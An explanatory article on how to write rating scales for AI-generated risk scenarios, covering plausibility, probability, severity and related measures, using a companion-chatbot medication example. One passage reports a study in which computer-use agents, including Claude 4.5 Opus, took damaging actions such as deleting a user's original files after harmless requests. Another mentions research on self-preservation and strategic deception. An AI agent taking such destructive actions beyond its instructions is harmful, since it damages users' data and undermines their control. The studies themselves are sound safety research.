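# Rating AI-generated risk scenarios for plausibility, probability, novelty and severity

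## What is being rated and what the scores are for

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could harm people and deciding which possible harms deserve attention. Companies and public bodies do it before they release a system and while the system is in use, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to do it. It starts with a list of things that could go wrong. People used to write these lists themselves, in workshops or from records of past incidents. Since about 2023, researchers have built tools that use a language model to write the list, which can produce thousands of entries, compared with a few dozen from a workshop. Somebody then has to judge the entries, usually by scoring each one on a few scales such as plausibility and severity.

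Each entry on such a list is a risk scenario, a short written account of how a given use of AI could lead to harm. The generator is whatever produced the scenario, which may be a single model, a group of models, a person or a team. Raters, who may be people or models, score the scenario using a rubric, which is the set of questions, scales and instructions for the task. Published studies use other terms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses "scenario" for the setting in which an AI system operates, such as hiring, and calls the entries "harms". Most later papers call them "risks".

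Scenarios vary widely in length. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) used single sentences of about ten words. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) gave raters a card with a statement of the risk and a note on its potential impact. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used stories averaging 342 words, set in the United States about five years ahead. Shorter texts leave raters to fill in more of the scenario (who is hurt, how, and in what circumstances), and two raters may fill it in differently.

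### How language models write risk scenarios

The simplest method is to give one model one prompt. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 to list uses of facial recognition across 46 domains and label each as existing, upcoming or unlikely. The model listed 138 uses and labelled eight unlikely, including tracking people's carbon footprints by their faces. The researchers dropped those eight, then used a second prompt to sort the uses into the risk classes of the AI Act. The output is a use with a legal label, which isn't a full risk scenario because it doesn't include who gets hurt or how.

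AHA! elicits harms by asking a model many narrow questions. Buçinca and colleagues built a grid pairing the people affected with the system's possible misbehaviours. In the hiring case, one cell holds an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. They turned each cell into an unfinished second-person story, which GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers completed by describing a harm. This produced 4,113 harms across five settings. The researchers judged 7% of them not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense in context, and nearly two thirds of that 7% came from the crowd workers. Together the crowd and the model covered more kinds of harm than either did alone.

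Later tools vary the method. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, had a model start from a developer's prompt and generate possible uses, then the people affected by each use, then the harms to those people. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, applied one structured prompt to 2,078 job tasks from a US government database of occupations. They asked for at most five scenarios per task, partly to keep out highly speculative ones, and ended with 8,356 scenarios.

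Other methods use several agents. In these studies, an agent is a language model with a role written into its prompt and no lasting memory or goals of its own. Many of these methods borrow from the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming technique that people can do with pen and paper. Participants write a trend or event in the middle of the page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers in a ring around the centre, ask the same question about each answer, and usually stop after the third ring. For example, if companion chatbots become common, lonely users might begin to ask the chatbots about their medicines, some might misread the answers and take the wrong dose, and doctors might then find that patients' records no longer match what the patients take.

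Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, used the wheel with teams of people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Under their rules, an impact goes onto the wheel only if the whole team finds it plausible. The team therefore filters the list for plausibility before any rater sees it, much as ExploreGen drops its unlikely uses. High plausibility scores for such a list are partly a result of this filtering.

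Fröhling and colleagues automated the wheel with six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They gave each agent an attitude to AI, ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, because in a pilot without attitudes more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. Each agent worked separately and received only its own earlier answers. After three rounds, the agents sorted their consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed the duplicates. For an AI toy that answers children's science questions, an average run produced 86 consequences, including 32 risks, 27 of them distinct. For a "griefbot", which imitates a dead relative, the figures were 110, 58 and 47.

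Zhou and colleagues connected their agents in a network. They began with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and had the model repeatedly name further stakeholders for each role until the list stopped growing or reached a set limit. Each agent then received the risks its neighbours had produced in the previous round and generated its own. The researchers ranked the risks by the network position of the agents that generated them, on the theory that agents linking otherwise separate groups would produce less obvious risks.

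### One scenario on five scales

Zhou and colleagues studied a companion chatbot, a program that offers conversation and emotional support. One entry on the resulting list of risks reads: "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." It is a good running example because it is easy to picture and its wording can cause rating problems. In this scenario, the user misunderstands advice that may itself be sound. A separate entry covers a chatbot that gives wrong or unclear health advice, so a rater who confuses the two is scoring a different scenario. In the network's own output, an agent in the role of clinical pharmacist worded the risk as "Misinterpreting medication instructions". That version doesn't mention anyone taking medicine incorrectly, so a rater has no injury to score for severity.

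The rubric of Govers and colleagues contains all five scales that recur in this field. The table applies its questions to the medication scenario.

| Scale | Points | Question for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1–5 | Could the use of a companion chatbot lead to this at all? |
| Probability | 1–7 | How likely is it that users will misread the advice and take medicine incorrectly? |
| Severity | 1–5 | If a user does take the medicine incorrectly, how bad is the harm? |
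| Novelty | 1–3 | Is this a mundane risk or an imaginative one? |
| Uniqueness | 1–3 | Does the risk belong to companion chatbots in particular, or would other AI systems carry it too? |

A scenario can score high on one scale and low on another. Almost everyone would call the medication scenario possible, but its probability depends on how many people ask a companion chatbot about medicines. Its severity ranges from a missed vitamin to a fatal overdose. Its uniqueness score is lower, whatever its other scores, because a general-purpose assistant could cause the same mistake. Some rubrics also include a scale for magnitude, the number of people the harm would affect, which Barnett and colleagues score separately from severity.

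All of these scales are ordinal. Their points have an order, but nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. Barnett and colleagues label 1 on their severity scale "Not Severe" and 5 "Extremely Severe". Descriptions like these, which tell raters what a score means, are called anchors. For the medication scenario, the step from 1 to 2 might be the difference between no effect and a day of nausea, and the step from 4 to 5 the difference between a long hospital stay and a death. Averaging treats those steps as equal. It also gives the same result for a scenario that two raters both scored 3 and one that they scored 1 and 5, which hides their disagreement about the second. Govers and colleagues analysed their scores with cumulative link models, a form of regression that uses the order of the points without assuming equal steps.

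### Three uses of the scores

Researchers use the scores to discard bad scenarios, rank the remaining ones, and compare generators. All three uses depend on reliability, which is how far the scores would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion, but they need different kinds of it. In an invented example, two raters score three entries from the chatbot list for plausibility. One gives 4 to the medication scenario, 3 to an overload that stops the service, and 2 to the stigma of being seen to use the chatbot. The other gives 3, 2 and 1. The raters put the scenarios in the same order even though they score each one differently.

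That disagreement is serious when the scores are used to discard scenarios. If everything below 3 is dropped, the first rater keeps two scenarios and the second keeps one. For this use, raters only need to agree on which side of the cut-off a scenario falls, so it makes no difference whether they give it a 4 or a 5. Keeping a bad scenario wastes some reading time, while a good one that is discarded may never come up again.

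Generating scenarios with AI creates a need to discard some of them. Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the output of AHA! and warned that it may replace the problem of thinking of harms with the demanding one of reviewing them. The obvious remedy, a plausibility cut-off, sometimes removes very little. Barnett and colleagues had a model rewrite their stories as though various policies were in force, and they dropped a set of policies if a story's plausibility fell below 3 out of 5, which happened in fewer than one case in a thousand.

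People also discard risks for reasons other than implausibility. Seven domain leaders reviewed the risks generated by Fröhling and colleagues' agents and rejected some, such as data breaches, because they would apply to any AI system. They rejected others because the technology could not plausibly cause them, the wording was too vague, the harm was too individual to count as systemic, or the outcome looked more like a benefit. Only the objection about causes is clearly about plausibility. Uniqueness covers the objection to generic risks, but none of the five scales covers vagueness. A list filtered for plausibility can therefore still contain many risks that a careful reader would reject.

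The two invented raters agree completely on ranking. One is stricter by a constant amount, which does not change the order as long as both score every entry. If they split the list between them, the strict rater's entries will rank too low. Even when raters agree, a five-point scale cannot separate many items. A single rater who scores the griefbot's 47 risks has to give at least ten of them the same score. Averaging over several raters breaks some of the ties, and so does using more than one scale. Fröhling and colleagues had their leaders place risks on a grid of likelihood against impact and treated the corner where both are high as the critical zone. Other researchers combine several scales into one composite score.

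Comparing generators requires less accuracy in each individual score than other uses do, but a more careful study design. Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without an AI assistant, and Zhou and colleagues compared their network with a single prompt and with agents outside any network. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024), compared general instruction-following models with models further trained on news coverage of AI, and examined which categories of harm each kind produced. When such a comparison uses average scores, one rater's mistake on one scenario hardly matters, because unrelated errors tend to cancel out over a long list. Errors that favour one generator do not cancel out, however long the list is. If the stricter of the two invented raters had scored only one generator's scenarios and the more lenient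 rater only the other's, the second generator would have come out a full point ahead purely because of who rated it.

The study by Fröhling and colleagues has this hazard, because 170 experts scored the agents' risks and a different 120 scored the risks that people had written. The researchers recruited both panels in the same way and did not tell them where the risks came from, so the panels are probably similar. Even so, a difference in scores could partly reflect a difference between the panels rather than the lists. The seven leaders scored both kinds of risk, which offers a partial check, but the group is small.

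### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

Validity is the degree to which scores measure what the study claims they measure, and reliable scores can lack it. Suppose twenty raters all give the medication scenario 6 out of 7 for probability because they have read the same news story about a poisoning. Their scores are highly reliable, but they measure how memorable the story was. Unreliable scores are less troublesome because the problem is easier to notice when scores change with every new panel.

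Ratings are also less valid when raters understand the question differently. For a maths tutoring app, Farsight generated the harm that students who do not use the app may feel left behind. Some participants thought this was crucial to consider, while others argued that harms should not count where the AI feature is absent. If both groups had scored this harm for plausibility, they would have been answering different questions, and their average score would not have been a valid answer to either.

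There is no answer key for checking the scores given to risk scenarios, because most scenarios describe harms that have not happened. Waiting to see which harms occur provides one only slowly. If a harm has not occurred after a year, it may be improbable, it may still happen, or the developers may have prevented it because they saw it on the list.

Records of past incidents fill part of the gap. *RiskLens* (2026) describes an earlier tool, BLIP, that extracts the undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles. But as La Malfa and colleagues point out, incident databases hold only harms that somebody observed, reported and made public. The slow loss of a professional skill, for example, rarely produces an event to report. Generated scenarios can also miss harms that appear in the records. When La Malfa and colleagues added 222 recorded incidents and 11 documented agent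 failures to their 8,356 generated scenarios, the recorded cases required a category for geopolitical and security risks that contained none of the generated scenarios. A scenario's absence from incident records is therefore weak evidence against it, and a long list of generated scenarios may still miss whole categories of risk.

Most studies use human judgement in place of an answer key. Herdel and colleagues treated a risk class as "ground truth" when at least two of three compliance experts agreed on it, and by that standard the model classified 94.5% of the uses correctly. However, the experts had seen the model's answer and its reasons before giving their own, and the researchers concede that some may have defaulted to it. Barnett and colleagues state that their scores reflect how much people think a policy would reduce harm, which may differ from how much it actually would.

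The gap is wider on some scales than on others. A researcher can check novelty today against a stated list of known risks. One documented case would show that the medication scenario is plausible, and hospital or poison-centre records could in principle yield its probability for a stated group of users over a stated year. No such records exist for the "Death App", a platform to match people who want to end their lives with service providers, which Fröhling and colleagues included among their cases. It was only a concept when they studied it, so one person's score for its probability can only be compared with other people's scores.

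## Writing the scales for plausibility and probability

A harm is plausible if a believable chain of events could lead to it from the way people use the system. Its probability is how often that chain would lead to the harm in a stated population over a stated period. The medication scenario is plausible because users can easily misread a chatbot's advice, but this doesn't establish its probability. The mistake might happen to one user in fifty each year, or to one in five million.

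A scenario with low plausibility also has low probability, because a harm that nothing could cause will not happen, but a highly plausible scenario can still be improbable. Plausibility is therefore useful for discarding bad scenarios and much less useful for ranking good ones, which may all be credible but differ a thousandfold in how often they occur.

### How published rubrics use the words

Govers and colleagues used a five-point scale for plausibility and a separate seven-point scale for probability. Plausibility sounds like a yes-or-no question, and the published wording has no anchors for the points between the two ends. A 3 could mean that the chain of events is shaky, that the rater isn't sure there is one, or that the harm happens now and then. A rater who takes it to mean the last of these is answering the probability question twice. The probability question leaves out the time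 period, population and safeguards, so each rater has to assume them. A 4 is above the middle of the plausibility scale but in the middle of the probability scale, so scores on the two can't be compared directly.

Barnett and colleagues used a single scale, which ran from "Not plausible" to "Extremely plausible" for lay raters. The language model that later replaced them was given a longer definition, which equates plausibility with the likelihood of the harm by 2029 in the United States. Under that definition, the low scores depend on causes. A story gets a 1 if it contradicts known constraints and a 2 if its mechanism is weak or unsupported. The top score depends on frequency, since a 5 requires a harm "already observed at scale". If doctors had documented three cases of the medication mistake, its causal chain would be beyond doubt, but it still wouldn't get a 5.

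Two other instructions in that rubric may help explain why the researchers' cut-off removed so little. The model had to give 3.0 when it could not determine plausibility, and the cut-off removed only scores below 3, so a story the model could not judge would survive. The anchor for 4.0 also includes a remark that most solid cases belong there, which encourages scores to bunch at 4.

These scales come from an earlier study, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), which cites the AI Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But the study's rubric has no probability scale. The researchers took the Act to be concerned with prevalence, which they measured with a magnitude scale for how many people a harm would affect. Magnitude doesn't measure probability, since a leak that exposes every user's conversations has a large magnitude even if it is very unlikely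 to happen.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, used "plausibility" even more loosely. They studied computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer's files and programs on a user's behalf. They made small changes to harmless instructions to find out which changes led an agent to do damage, such as deleting a user's original files after a request to clean up. A language model scored each proposed test on several scales from 0 to 100. The questions for one scale, "harm plausibility", are mostly about causation, including whether the harm is a credible result of the ambiguous instruction, but the scale's anchors describe how bad the damage is. A score of 25 means a minor inconvenience, 50 means moderate harm that is reversible or limited, and 100 means irreversible damage or a critical security violation. A rater who follows the anchors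 would give 100 to a far-fetched scenario in which passwords are stolen and 25 to a trivial mistake that happens constantly. Combining this score with a severity score would therefore count severity twice.

In another prompt from the same study, Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring "contextual plausibility" separately from "harm severity". The plausibility scale runs from actions with no logical connection to the user's task, through related actions that fall outside any likely way of doing it, to actions that a simple misreading could cause in the normal course of the work. This is close to a pure scale of causal credibility. However, the prompt with the damage anchors uses "contextual plausibility" to mean whether the files and programs mentioned in the instruction exist.

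A plausibility label can also depend on the rater's standard of proof. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates eight properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception, on a scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible". The researchers labelled each property under strict, baseline and generous judgements of validity, and none kept the same label under all three. Agency went from "speculative" to "highly plausible". If a rubric doesn't state how much evidence each score requires, raters' scores could differ for the same reason.

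### What a probability question has to fix

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 with a companion chatbot concerns a dose of medicine, that the user misreads the advice in one of every 100 such conversations, and that one misreading in ten ends with the user taking the medicine incorrectly. Multiplying these invented figures gives one case per million conversations. If each user has 50 conversations a year, raters who accept every figure could still give any of these answers:

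| How the rater understands the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will it happen in a given conversation? | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Will it happen to a given user this year? | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Will it happen to anyone this year in a trial with 1,000 users? | About 5% |
| Will it happen to anyone this year among 2 million users? | Virtually certain, with about 100 cases expected |

The last two answers use the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one case in n independent conversations when each has probability p. The trial has 50,000 conversations a year and the full service has 100 million. Two raters who agree about every fact could give this scenario a 1 and a 7 on a seven-point scale.

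When a system has many users, asking about "at least one case anywhere" also fails to distinguish common harms from rarer ones. If the medication mistake were ten times rarer, 2 million users would still produce about ten cases a year, so the answer would still be close to certainty. A rate per user would show the tenfold difference. The at-least-one question suits harms that would affect a whole society at once and harms so grave that the main concern is whether they happen at all.

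Jones and colleagues counted an instruction as dangerous for an agent if it caused harm in at least one of three runs, because a single unsafe run is a real vulnerability. That is reasonable in security testing, but it gives higher figures than a rate per run. An instruction with a 20% chance of causing harm in each run would be counted as dangerous about 49% of the time. The rate also depends on whether instructions or tasks are counted. In one set of 30 especially dangerous instructions, automatic scoring found that 80% led Claude 4.5 Opus to do harm. Those instructions covered 12 tasks, and each task had at least one instruction that led to harm, so the rate per task was 100%.

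The period also needs careful wording. Barnett and colleagues' rubric refers to harm occurring "in 2029" in one place and to what is feasible "by 2029" in another. If a harm has a 10% chance of happening each year, it has a 10% chance of happening in 2029 but a 41% chance of happening at least once in the five years through 2029.

Raters also need to know which safeguards to assume. If the chatbot refused nine out of ten questions about doses and sent the user to a pharmacist, the invented rate would fall roughly tenfold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a fixed five-year horizon and a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. Barnett and colleagues made a less visible assumption by including weak or ignored labels on AI-generated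 content in their list of trends to extrapolate, which favours any story in which a label fails.

The remaining choice is which event to rate. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some survey participants read about a use of AI, then described a problematic outcome and its consequence. They rated how likely the outcome was, and how likely the consequence was assuming the outcome happened. Other participants read a scenario in which the researchers had included a failure. They rated how likely that scenario "or something similar" was, which covers a wider set of events. They then rated how likely the consequence was without being told what to assume, so they may or may not have taken the failure as given. In the invented figures for the chatbot, the probability that the user takes the medicine incorrectly is one in ten once they have misread the advice, but one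 in a million before the conversation begins.

### Words and numbers

That survey used a verbal scale, with points such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely". Verbal scales are quick to use, and raters don't have to pretend to be precise. But each rater decides individually what probability a word stands for.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, measured how people's estimates change when they are asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. They recruited 264 native English speakers with degrees and showed them diagrams of the forces acting on British house prices and on Covid-19 deaths in England. Participants saw the current figure and gave a high and a low future value of the kind assigned to their group.

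People given the same word and diagram still answered very differently. For "plausible" house prices with the simpler diagram, the gap between a person's high and low values averaged about £100,000, with a standard deviation of about £94,000. Some of that spread must come from different beliefs about the housing market rather than from the wording.

"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar estimates. For Covid deaths, the ranges did not differ significantly. For house prices, the "plausible" range was somewhat wider, but the reported p-value of 0.039 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Participants could still distinguish the words when asked about their meaning. In the group that had worked with "plausible", answers about a compelling story, sound causal links and the absence of obstacles formed one cluster, separate from answers about strong evidence and past occurrence.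 A researcher who puts both words in a rubric without defining them may therefore collect much the same judgement twice, so raters need to see the definitions as they score.

Numerical estimates mean the same thing to every rater, so if one rater writes "50 users in a million", the others can dispute it. Numbers also distinguish better between rare harms, because "very unlikely" can mean both one in a hundred and one in a million. The main danger is that readers may mistake the estimates for measurements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected probability distributions, which let experts show how unsure they were, but the researchers still warn that the averages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. A scale of wide numerical bands, each ten times the one below, is almost as clear and requires less precision.

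### The conjunction effect

The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability of A, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. This conjunction rule, described by Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, may be the simplest law of probability. People often break it, because a combination of events can fit their idea of how things go better than one of its parts does. Tversky and Kahneman found such errors among lay people and experts, whether the same people or different people judged the combination and the single event.

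The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an example in which one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures for this narrower event. The mention of an invasion may have alerted the second group to a cause that the first had not considered, in which case the second group's estimate was reasonable and the first group's was too low. The comparison shows that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent, but it can't show which set is wrong.

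Model-written stories contain many details of this kind. In one of the stories used by Barnett and colleagues, a reporter notices a headline recommending pesticide for weight loss, a labourer is tempted to try it, an unnamed adversary slants the mayor's news briefings, and AI-written headlines drive an activist to despair. All of this happening in one small city is far less likely than AI-written news misleading somebody somewhere. But the details make the story easy to picture, and the rubric rewards a well-constructed story by listing internal coherence among the grounds for judging likelihood. Telling raters to focus on events and mechanisms instead of prose style helps only partly, because added events can mislead them as easily as polished prose.

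The medication scenario could gain detail in the same way. A widower who has just changed his blood-pressure tablets asks the chatbot about them at midnight, reads "twice a day" as two tablets at once, and faints on the stairs. Each added fact rules out cases that the original sentence covered, so the probability can only fall. But the longer version is a better basis for judging plausibility, because it spells out a causal chain that the original sentence leaves the reader to imagine.

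It therefore makes sense to use different texts for the two questions. Raters can judge plausibility from the full story, and probability from a single sentence that names the harm and its cause, with an instruction to count every case of that kind. If the sentence leaves out the cause, raters may overlook a route to the harm, as some of the forecasters perhaps did.

Asking raters for a count, such as a number of users out of 1,000, may also help. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, examines Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people work with frequencies. Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach, but much less so to the attempt to undermine Kahneman and Tversky's findings. A count takes no extra effort and makes the population explicit, so it is worth using even if it removes only part of the error. Raters could also estimate the probability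 of each step and multiply the results, as in the invented medication figures. This shows how much each extra condition lowers the overall probability, although the product covers only the route that the steps describe.

A small pilot can show whether added detail is raising the probability ratings in a particular study. The researcher gives half the raters a one-sentence version of the scenario and the other half the full story, and asks both for a probability. If the story scores higher even though the sentence already names the cause, the reason is probably the added detail rather than new information. A generator that writes longer stories will then have an unfair advantage.

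### Surprise as an alternative

Derbyshire and colleagues object to relying on either plausibility or probability. In their view, people judge both by what has already happened and what they already know, while surprises come from what they don't know. A low probability may mean that a harm is rare, or only that the estimate is based on little knowledge, and it would be unwise to dismiss an extreme outcome for the second reason. This applies particularly to new uses of AI, which have little or no track record.

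Their remedy is to ask for surprising values, which widened the gap between people's high and low estimates in the experiment. For house prices, the average gap was £174,000 to £213,000 in the "surprising" group, depending on the diagram, against £83,000 to £100,000 in the "plausible" group. The result for Covid deaths was in the same direction but is less secure, because a few participants gave enormous figures. The participants were also not experts in either subject and worked alone online, whereas scenario planning usually takes place in groups over several days.

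A wider range is more likely to contain the eventual outcome, but that alone doesn't make it a good guide to action, since the widest possible range would contain every outcome. Someone still has to decide which harms to deal with first, as Barnett and colleagues point out about regulators with scarce resources. Derbyshire and colleagues do not really dispute this. They offer their method as a complement to ordinary risk analysis, and its next stage ranks groups of causes by uncertainty and impact and keeps only the top two. Surprise is best used as a follow-up to the probability question. The rater first gives a best estimate, which the researcher uses for ranking, and then a figure so high that it would be surprising. When the two are far apart, the scenario deserves investigation even if its rank is low.

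### Recommended wording

For plausibility, raters read the full scenario, a description of the system and a list of its safeguards. They then answer this question:

> Think of people using the companion chatbot as described, with the safeguards listed. Is there a believable chain of events from that use to this harm? Ignore how often it would happen and how bad it would be.

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
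| 1 | At least one step is impossible or contradicts known facts |
| 2 | No step is impossible, but at least one has no explanation |
| 3 | Every step has an explanation, but at least one rests on assumption alone |
| 4 | Evidence from this or similar systems supports every step |
| 5 | Someone has documented this harm from this kind of use |

"Cannot judge" should be a separate answer with no number, so that raters who don't know don't pick a middling score. An unprecedented harm can score 3 if its causes make sense, so a cut-off that removes only scores of 1 and 2 will keep it. This partly answers the objection of Derbyshire and colleagues.

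For probability, raters see one sentence naming the harm and its cause, and the same list of safeguards:

> Out of 1 million adults in the United States who use the chatbot during 2027, with the safeguards listed, how many will take medicine incorrectly at least once that year because they misunderstood its advice? Count every such case, whatever the details. Give your best estimate, then a number so high that it would surprise you.

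The researcher converts the best estimate, in people per million users, to a score. Fewer than 1 scores 1, from 1 to 9 scores 2, from 10 to 99 scores 3, and so on by factors of ten up to 7 for 100,000 or more. The invented rate of one user in 20,000 is 50 in a million, which scores 3. For a harm that would strike a whole society at once, the question becomes "What are the chances out of 100 that this will happen at least once in the United States during 2027?" Those scenarios need a separate ranking, because a chance out of 100 and a number of users per million are not on the same scale.

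## Writing the scale for severity

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. A rater who gives the medication scenario a low severity score because the mistake seems rare is rating probability a second time.

Clinical researchers use the same condition. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists judged the severity of errors in prescriptions for feeding sick children through a vein. They assumed that every error had reached the patient, and the researchers removed the two categories for errors that don't. Raters of a one-sentence risk scenario have to imagine the details, but the neonatologists were given each child's age, weight, medicines and recent laboratory results.

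Severity also differs from magnitude, which is the number of people the harm reaches. A leak of every user's conversations may only embarrass most of them, while a fatal overdose affects one user and is as severe as a harm to one person can be. Duration is how long the harm lasts, and reversibility is whether the person can recover. An allergic reaction can be life-threatening but over in a day, whereas slight hearing loss is much milder but may be permanent. If a rubric covers all of this with one question, each rater has to decide how to weigh a brief danger against a small lasting loss, and nobody can tell from the score what they decided.

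### Worst, typical and average outcomes

The medication scenario has many possible outcomes even once the mistake has happened. Suppose 1,000 users have taken medicine incorrectly, with these invented results:

| Score | Outcome | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No noticeable effect | 550 |
| 2 | Symptoms that pass without treatment | 250 |
| 3 | Treatment outside hospital | 150 |
| 4 | Hospital stay | 45 |
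| 5 | Death | 5 |

A rater who imagines the worst outcome gives the scenario a 5. One who imagines the typical outcome gives it a 1, because more than half of the users notice nothing. A third calculates the average, (550 × 1 + 250 × 2 + 150 × 3 + 45 × 4 + 5 × 5) ÷ 1,000, which is about 1.7, and rounds it to 2. All three accept the same facts, so recruiting better-informed raters wouldn't make the scores more similar.

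It is better to ask raters about the spread of outcomes than to tell them which outcome to imagine. Raters told to imagine the worst case would agree, but almost any scenario about health can end in a death, so most scenarios would score 5 and the scale couldn't rank them. If they were told to imagine the typical case instead, the five deaths wouldn't affect the rating.

Raters also need a baseline for comparison. One of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to compare the resulting deaths with those under the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that the same patients might not get. In the medication scenario, the baseline could be a user who takes the correct dose, or one who never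 asks the chatbot and misreads the leaflet. The correct dose is the better baseline for severity, because how much the chatbot adds to mistakes that people would make anyway is a question about probability.

### Endpoints, anchors and bands

Barnett and colleagues' severity scale runs from "Not Severe" to "Extremely Severe". It is quick to write and applies to anything, but raters have to decide for themselves what each point means. Someone who thinks of everyday accidents may give a hospital stay a 4, while someone who has just scored a cyberattack on a power grid may give the same stay a 2. Because of such differences, scores from different studies can't be compared.

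Anchors, such as casualty counts or dollar ranges, give raters less freedom to interpret each level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. "Substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, and "substantial" financial loss means $1 million to $100 million. The researchers tested the scale with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. They then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so the scale now has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

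Many of these anchors combine severity with magnitude. Under the invented rates used so far, 2 million chatbot users would make about 100 medication mistakes a year, causing two or three deaths in five years, which is "substantial". With 200 million users there would be about 250 deaths, which is "severe", although the risk to each user is the same. For harms that affect people one at a time, a combined scale therefore makes the score depend on the size of the market. It may still be the only practical choice for a risk such as the collapse of shared public truth, which has no meaningful severity for one person.

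Such a table also implies exchange rates between deaths and money. The "substantial" level equates 1 death with a loss of $1 million, but the threshold for "catastrophic" equates 1 million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The researchers acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

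Probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft, uses wide numerical bands. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, define six bands for harm from AI systems:

| Level | Label | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
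| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

The thresholds for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Level 2 starts at about 21 deaths, level 3 at 21 × 34, level 4 at 21 × 34 × 55, and so on, with rounding. The researchers made the multiplier grow with each level to reflect how harm from AI could cascade through society. Because the multiplier grows, averaging the level numbers makes no sense.

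Bands tied to quantities let assessors use evidence, such as records of similar events or the number of users, and let critics dispute that evidence. But a precise table can still contain mistakes. This one equates a death with $10 million of damage at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, but with $1 million at level 4. In the column for jobs, level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year and level 5 at 15,000, which must be a slip. Read literally, the column puts the loss of 100,000 jobs at both level 2 and level 5. Anyone who writes a table of anchors should check that every column rises from each level to the next.

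Wisakanto and colleagues also let assessors give one scenario several severity levels, each with its own likelihood. An assessor can then record both a likely small harm and an unlikely large one, without having to choose between the typical outcome and the worst one.

A single fatal overdose would probably get a 5 on a scale that labels only its endpoints. It is level 3 of 5 in the Delphi rubric, because it is one casualty, and level 1 of 6 in the bands. The bands suit comparisons between threats to whole societies, but they are poorly suited to sorting a companion chatbot's risks to individual users, because most of those risks would fall below the bottom level.

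### Clinical scales and their reliability

Hospitals have long needed to grade harm to individual patients. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a body in the United States, publishes an index with nine categories. In the version by NCC MERP (2022), they are roughly as follows:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
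| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient without causing harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or action to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention |
| F | Temporary harm that needed a hospital stay, or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Intervention was necessary to keep the patient alive |
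| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

The index separates temporary from permanent harm, which most rubrics for AI risks don't. Its order is open to dispute, because a patient whom doctors resuscitate and who recovers fully is in category H, above a patient in category G who never recovers. The upper categories also depend heavily on treatment, so no category clearly fits a user who is sick at home for a day, calls nobody and recovers without any intervention. This gap is minor in a hospital, where staff are watching, but matters more for a chatbot whose users are alone.

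*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) tested how consistently people use the index by having 101 users of a medication error database classify 27 scenarios. Their kappa was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. Giving participants a paper or computer algorithm to guide them made no difference.

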